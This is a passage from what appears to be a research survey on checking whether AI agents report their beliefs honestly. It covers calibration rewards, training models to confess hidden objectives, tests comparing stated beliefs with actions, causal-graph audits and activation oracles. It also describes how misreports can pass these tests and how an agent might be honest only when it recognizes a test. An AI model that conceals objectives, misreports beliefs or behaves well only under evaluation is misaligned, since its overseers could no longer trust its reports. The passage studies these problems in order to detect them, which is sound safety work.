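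Such a system would treat an evaluator's verdict as one more event to explain. Given the verdict 0.26, it might infer that the evaluators had looked up the raw share, and it would gain nothing by agreeing with them. If the hospital's records fit more than one causal graph, it would average the answers those graphs imply, so its report would reflect some of its uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues say that their training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. If that solution is honest, training favors honest agents over simulators, and the theorem doesn't apply to a system that reaches it. But someone still has to show that the solution is honest about variables people can't observe. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also cover systems without goals, and they mention Scientist AI by name. The system also has to learn which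 part of its theories people mean by "recover" or "severe". If it learns this from people's own statements, it could confuse what is true with what people would say.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system's prior, the weight it gives each theory before seeing data, to favor honest theories without hidden agendas. If the prior does this by favoring simple theories, the objection to complexity penalties applies here too, because imitating people may be simpler than translating. They present Scientist AI as a research plan, so there is no evidence yet from a trained system that has answered questions its evaluators couldn't.

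### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can already use proper scoring rules in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model reason about a question, then give an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer was right. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between $q$ and that result. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

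$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which is another way of steering toward an outcome that is easy to predict. Combining the log score with the reward for correct answers doesn't fix this because, by the same calculation, an answer certain to be wrong would earn more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

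Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science:

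| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, with a second model rating its confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

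The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task while reducing accuracy only slightly. On the other tests, it halved the untrained model's error, but the remaining average of 21 percentage points is still large. Damani and colleagues say that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often high, and that the model may confidently give contradictory answers to the same question. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result, with an error of 10 percentage points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere.

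Some of the gain came from the extra thinking. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model not to reason about its uncertainty, its answers on the training task shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its calibration error on that task rose from 0.03 to 0.09. On the other tests, the error rose from 0.21 to 0.26. A length penalty could therefore make a model's stated confidence less reliable even if its answers stayed as accurate.

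The second model in the table did nearly as well at rating confidence, although it was a separate network trained on the first model's answers and whether each was marked correct. A model can therefore be well calibrated by predicting which answers will be marked correct, without reporting its own beliefs. If the answer key contains a predictable mistake, the reward is highest when the model gives the mistaken answer with high confidence. The same is true of newer work that scores stated confidence against an answer key, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which uses the same combined reward, and the Brier-only training that *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares with its own method.

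Damani and colleagues also used answer keys to check the results of the six other tests. Such tests show how far calibration carries over to new topics, but not what a model does when its evaluators would be wrong. Researchers could test that with simulated hospitals. They would train a model on hospitals that assigned treatment by lot, with evaluators who look up raw shares, then test it on hospitals where doctors chose the sickest patients for treatment. They would know the true effects, so they could count how often the model reported them and how often it gave the evaluators' answer instead. To tell dishonesty from ignorance, they would also need some sign of what the model believed, such as its own treatment choices.

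### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether honesty about small things carries over to larger ones. They wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. In one, the model answered correctly and then confirmed this when asked. In the other, it gave a false answer and then admitted it.

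They then gave the model long tasks with instructions that included a secret objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only one expensive airline. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original model denied it every time. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no such objective, for an $F_1$ score of 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The training had involved no secrets and no tasks of this kind, so the model's tendency to admit things generalized well beyond what it was trained on.

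A follow-up experiment separated honesty from truthfulness. Li and colleagues picked very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, apparently because it believed it. Most of the improvement on the secret-objective tasks disappeared when they trained the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contrary to its belief, and much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answer true. Developers therefore have reason to be careful with questions the model can't answer, since correct labels on them may teach it to say things it doesn't believe.

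The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore have occurred because the model was less likely to follow the instruction to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. The model could also read its secret objective in its instructions. A hospital agent that had learned in training to steer doctors toward predictable treatments would have no written objective to read, so it might be unable to describe what it was doing even if it would otherwise confess.

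## Do stated beliefs match behaviour when they are tested?

An agent that can't describe what training taught it still has to act, so a principal can compare what it says with what it does. The agent's goals complicate this comparison because they also affect its actions. For example, the booking agent that wanted to avoid unused clinic places behaved as if it expected fewer patients to recover. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two tests that work without knowing what the agent wants. The tests assume only that the agent is roughly rational, meaning that it tends to pick actions it expects to turn out well by its own standards, with some randomness.

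### Two tests that leave the agent's goals open

Suppose the hospital's agent reads a patient's notes and states the probability that the case is severe. In a separate conversation, without seeing that answer, it reads the same notes and decides whether to move the patient to a specialist ward. Take 200 patients for whom it reported 0.50:

| | Patients | Turned out to be severe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moved them | 100 | 70 |
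| Agent left them where they were | 100 | 30 |

The agent's reports of 0.50 look good, since half of these patients were severely ill. But its choices separate severe cases from mild ones better than its reports do, so it can't have acted on a belief of 0.50. If it had, it would have moved severe and mild patients equally often, whether it liked moving patients, disliked it or chose at random.

The first test is therefore whether the agent's action helps predict the outcome once we know the report. In the example, predicting severity from the report alone gives an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who also knows the agent's decision can predict 0.70 or 0.30, which lowers the error by 16%, to 0.21.

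The test assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome. Suppose instead that the agent likes moving older patients and doesn't realize that they are more often severely ill. Its choices would then predict severity better than its reports do, even though it had reported everything it believed. Yamin and colleagues exclude this case by assumption because no observer could tell such a preference from a belief.

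An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes the first test. The second test is whether the agent's choices change consistently with its reports. With two actions, the share of patients it moves must either keep rising or keep falling as the reported probability rises. If it moves 10% of patients at a report of 0.2, 60% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.8, no goal explains its choices. If it moves 90%, 40% and 10% at the same reports, it passes, because it may prefer to move mild cases to the ward.

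With more actions, let $q_a(p)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ when it reports $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more that action is worth to it if the condition is present than if it is absent. The sum

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$$

must then rise with $p$. The tester doesn't know the values $d_a$, so the agent fails only if no choice of them works. In this invented example, the agent can rule out a disease, defer to a doctor or diagnose it, and the last column gives these actions the values 0, 0.5 and 1:

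| Reported probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, but the sum rises by 0.4 at each step. No other values between 0 and 1 would make the smallest step larger than 0.4, so that is the agent's score on this test. A negative score would mean that its choices can't be made consistent with its reports.

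Yamin and colleagues prove that these two tests are the most anyone can require without assuming something about the agent's goals or looking inside it. If an agent passes both, some roughly rational agent that sincerely held the reported beliefs would produce exactly the same data.

### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues gave language models two tasks based on real patient data, diagnosing structural heart disease and diabetes. Two more tasks, about infants and children with a fever or persistent crying, came from probability models built by a pediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions, and the language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings.

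All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The next table shows how much knowing the model's action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis, compared with knowing only its report:

| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
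| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% |

A negative number means adding the action made the predictions slightly worse. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That conclusion fits the fever and diabetes tasks better than heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left a noticeable amount of information out of its reports. Adjusting the reports to match how often the conditions occurred didn't remove the failures, so the models weren't just overstating or understating every probability in the same way.

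The models did better on the second test. Their choices clearly changed with their reports in nine combinations of model and task, and the results were compatible with this pattern in six more. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If it forms a slightly different estimate in each conversation, its action reflects a second look at the notes, which adds information even if both answers were sincere. Stated probabilities can also be useful when they are incomplete. Smolin and Wilder found that they measure a model's beliefs relatively well, especially for highly capable models.

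### Misreports that pass both tests

Yamin and colleagues warn that passing the tests doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. A pass means only that the tests didn't refute the report on the kind of cases they covered.

Even a simple lie can pass both tests. Suppose an agent always reports half the probability it believes, so it reports 0.25 when it believes 0.50. If it reports the same probability for two patients, it also holds the same belief about both, so its actions add no information beyond its reports. Its choices also still change steadily with its reports.

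Comparing the reports with what happened would expose this agent, since twice as many patients would have the condition as it claimed. But both this comparison and the first test require knowing the outcomes. If the hospital asks what would happen under a treatment it never gives, only the second test is available, which can't detect the lie.

### Forecasting one's own role-play

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how they will act when playing a character. It used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. The model first predicted how attributes such as age or education would affect the players' decisions, then played the game as 50 different characters.

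The researchers ranked the values of each attribute, such as age groups, by how much the model expected the characters to send or trust, and again by how much they actually sent. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and −1 means that they are reversed. These are the medians over nine attributes:

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
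| Trust, without reading the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Reading the rules didn't make the predictions of trust more accurate, and for two of the models it made them worse. Results also varied widely between attributes, which the medians don't show. All three models always got the order right for openness to experience, but the correlation for education was negative every time. This may be because Mannekote and colleagues assigned personality traits at random, while education was already part of each character. Differences between educated and uneducated characters could therefore have come from income or age, the same confounding problem as the hospital's.

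The models could also get the order right but the size wrong. When they predicted dollar amounts, their estimate of how much of the variation openness would explain was off by more than 50 percentage points. Reminding models of their own predictions during the game made some of them more consistent, but giving them different beliefs to act on tended to make them less consistent. Predictions of an individual character's actions became less accurate further into the future.

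The study used older, fairly small models, and its questions were about the behavior of characters the models played. A model could report its own beliefs about medicine accurately and still be bad at predicting how it will play a trusting 60-year-old.

### Keeping to a declared causal graph

A causal graph has testable implications. If the hospital's agent says that only severity and treatment affect recovery, then changing the patient's bed number should not change its forecast. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* applies this test to university admissions and loan defaults. A model first states a causal graph for the task, then predicts individual cases in new conversations that don't include the graph. The audit changes details that should be irrelevant according to the graph, and checks whether the model uses information that arises only after the outcome.

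The graphs often had clear implications, but the models' predictions frequently contradicted them. Neither random variation in the answers nor instability in the graphs fully explained this, and reminding the models of their graphs didn't fully fix it.

A model is sometimes right to use later information. A letter demanding repayment is excellent evidence that someone has defaulted, but it doesn't exist yet when a bank decides whether to grant the loan. An audit therefore has to specify whether the model is judging if someone has defaulted or deciding whether to lend.

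A related paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, argues that people should treat a declared graph as a public contract. When a model follows a false graph, people can criticize and correct the graph, but correcting it may not change the decisions of a model that ignores it. On this view, a principal should check that a model follows its stated reasons before debating whether those reasons are good.

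Researchers can also edit a model's stated reasons directly. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test in which a model fills in a checklist before making a decision. The experimenter then edits the checklist so that it implies a different decision, without changing the case itself. If the model relies on the checklist, its decision should change too. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues propose asking a model how it would respond to a different input, which gives a claim that can be compared with its actual behaviour.

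### Asking about a treatment, then offering it

None of these studies has the same model estimate a patient's chance of recovery under each treatment and then choose the treatment. The diagnostic tasks come close, but a diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. The graph audit tests causal claims, but through predictions rather than choices.

The hospital could run the missing test itself. In one conversation, the agent reports each patient's chance of recovery with and without the drug. In another, it picks which patients it would treat if there were only enough of the drug for half of them. The hospital then decides by coin flip who actually gets the drug.

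Suppose the agent reports 0.50 with the drug and 0.25 without it for every patient, but picks only the mild cases, who gain most. Among the patients the coin assigns to treatment, 80% of the agent's picks recover and 20% of the others do. If the agent had known nothing beyond what it reported, both groups would have recovered about half the time, so it evidently knew something about severity that its reports left out. This is the first test of Yamin and colleagues applied to an intervention, and again the hospital doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

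A hospital that can't assign the drug at random could still check whether the agent picks a patient more often when it reports a larger benefit. However, an agent that halved every probability it reported would pass this check.

### Do the answers fit together?

A principal can also check an agent's answers for contradictions without observing outcomes or the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent says that a patient has a 45% chance of recovering and a 60% chance of not recovering. Someone could sell it two bets, one on each result, for 45 cents and 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.05 and pay out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

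*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for contradictions in a model's forecasts about stocks. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. If its answers contradict each other, someone can bet against them and profit whatever happens. This guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked. It was at least 0.1% in 48 cases and at least 1% in 6. The contradictions were mostly small, but they were real, since rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.005%.

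Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities add up across groups of patients. If half of all patients have severe illness, and the agent gives severe cases a 20% chance of recovery and mild ones 80%, it should give a patient of unknown severity 50%. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

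*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) presents a check for causal claims about pairs of variables. Suppose age, blood pressure and length of hospital stay are standardised, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. A model outputs three claims: age raises blood pressure by 0.5, age lengthens the stay by 0.5 in total, and blood pressure lengthens the stay by 0.5. Each claim on its own exactly explains the correlation between its two variables.

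These claims don't fit together. Age's total effect on length of stay is 0.5, of which $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ passes through blood pressure and the other 0.25 is direct. Age therefore adds $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ to the correlation between blood pressure and length of stay, on top of the 0.5 from blood pressure's own effect. That makes 0.625, but the real correlation is 0.5. A hidden confounder would have to cancel the extra 0.125 exactly. Jahn and Janzing treat such coincidences as evidence that some of the claims are wrong, and their score is negative when the combined model needs more hidden confounding than the separate claims do.

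In the first experiment, language models answered questions about seven facts about countries, including income, literacy, smoking and life expectancy. Many of the models got negative scores, while randomly generated effects scored above zero. More capable models tended to do better. In a second experiment, models stated only which variables affected which others and which shared a hidden cause. Only one set of answers was free of contradictions. It linked every pair of variables, which leaves little room for contradiction but also gives a principal very little information.

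These checks can catch mistakes, but they are weak evidence of honesty. An agent can pass them by consistently answering from the wrong causal graph or by imitating a careful but mistaken expert. An honest agent can also fail them, because making hundreds of answers agree takes computation that may bring it no reward.

### Reading beliefs from the network

Looking inside the network might reveal a belief that the model's words and actions don't. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They told a model something false, such as that the capital of France is New York, and asked it for the capital. While it reasoned, they copied its internal state into another run of the same model, which had to describe what that state represented. They then counted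 how often this run mentioned Paris and how often it mentioned New York.

The answer that dominated inside the model tended to match the one it gave. When the researchers strengthened the answer the model hadn't chosen, its preference shifted toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any such shift as a success, even if the model still gave its original answer.

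The models could report these states only roughly. After seeing 30 labelled examples, they had to classify an answer's internal strength as low, medium or high. They were right 34% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But Gemma's reports changed when the researchers altered its internal state without changing the question, so it wasn't relying on the wording alone.

This method may not measure belief in the ordinary sense. Telling a model to treat the user as the authority strengthened the user's false answer inside the model. The model may have come to accept the claim, or it may only have been preparing to output it. In the hospital's agent, the same measurement could pick up the 0.26 that the evaluators expect.

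Another approach is to use a second language model, called an activation oracle, which takes the first model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracle identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It identified a secret word only 21% of the time, though this was a large improvement on the 4% for the best earlier method.

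In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, such as their favorite foods. The oracle, given only the internal activity that a person's name produced, named the right fact about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, so it is hard to tell whether the oracle has found anything that wasn't in the text.

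A more recent study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether these tools help explain why a model did something. It collected unexpected behavior from ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts and measured what changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. It did no better with an activation oracle, or with either of two other tools for reading internal activity, than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

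Most of these behaviors were simple, such as coding errors, so the tools might do better at detecting deliberate concealment. But a hospital that found "severity" and "recovery" in its agent's internal activity would face the same difficulty, because it wouldn't know which one the agent thinks causes the other.

The same study had more success when it trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The researchers checked each prediction by making the edit. Both models' predictions improved considerably, even on a kind of prompt that hadn't appeared in their training. Each prediction is a causal claim a model makes about itself, and anyone who can rerun the model can check it.

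### When the model recognizes the test

An agent that can tell tests from real decisions could be honest only in tests, and it wouldn't need to be very good at telling them apart. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests, mistakes 20% of real questions for tests, and misreports whenever it classifies a question as real. It would misreport in 10% of tests and 80% of real cases. If the hospital ran 20 tests, it would have about a 12% chance of finding no false reports, even if it could spot every one that occurred.

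Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. These remarks don't show that recognizing the test changed the answer, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues say that tools for reading a model's internal activity might reveal awareness of being evaluated, but they advise treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive. To find out whether recognizing the test made a difference, researchers would have to vary how test-like the question looks while keeping the case the same, and see whether the report changes.

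The tests in this section would often be easy for the agent to recognize, because they ask for a bare probability, repeat the same case several times, or describe a patient in a few standardized phrases. The hospital could instead test the agent on ordinary patients, asking for a forecast and a decision in separate conversations and comparing both with what happens. The agent then couldn't behave well only when tested, because its ordinary work would be the test. But it could still notice which questions nobody will ever be able to check, and misreport only on those.
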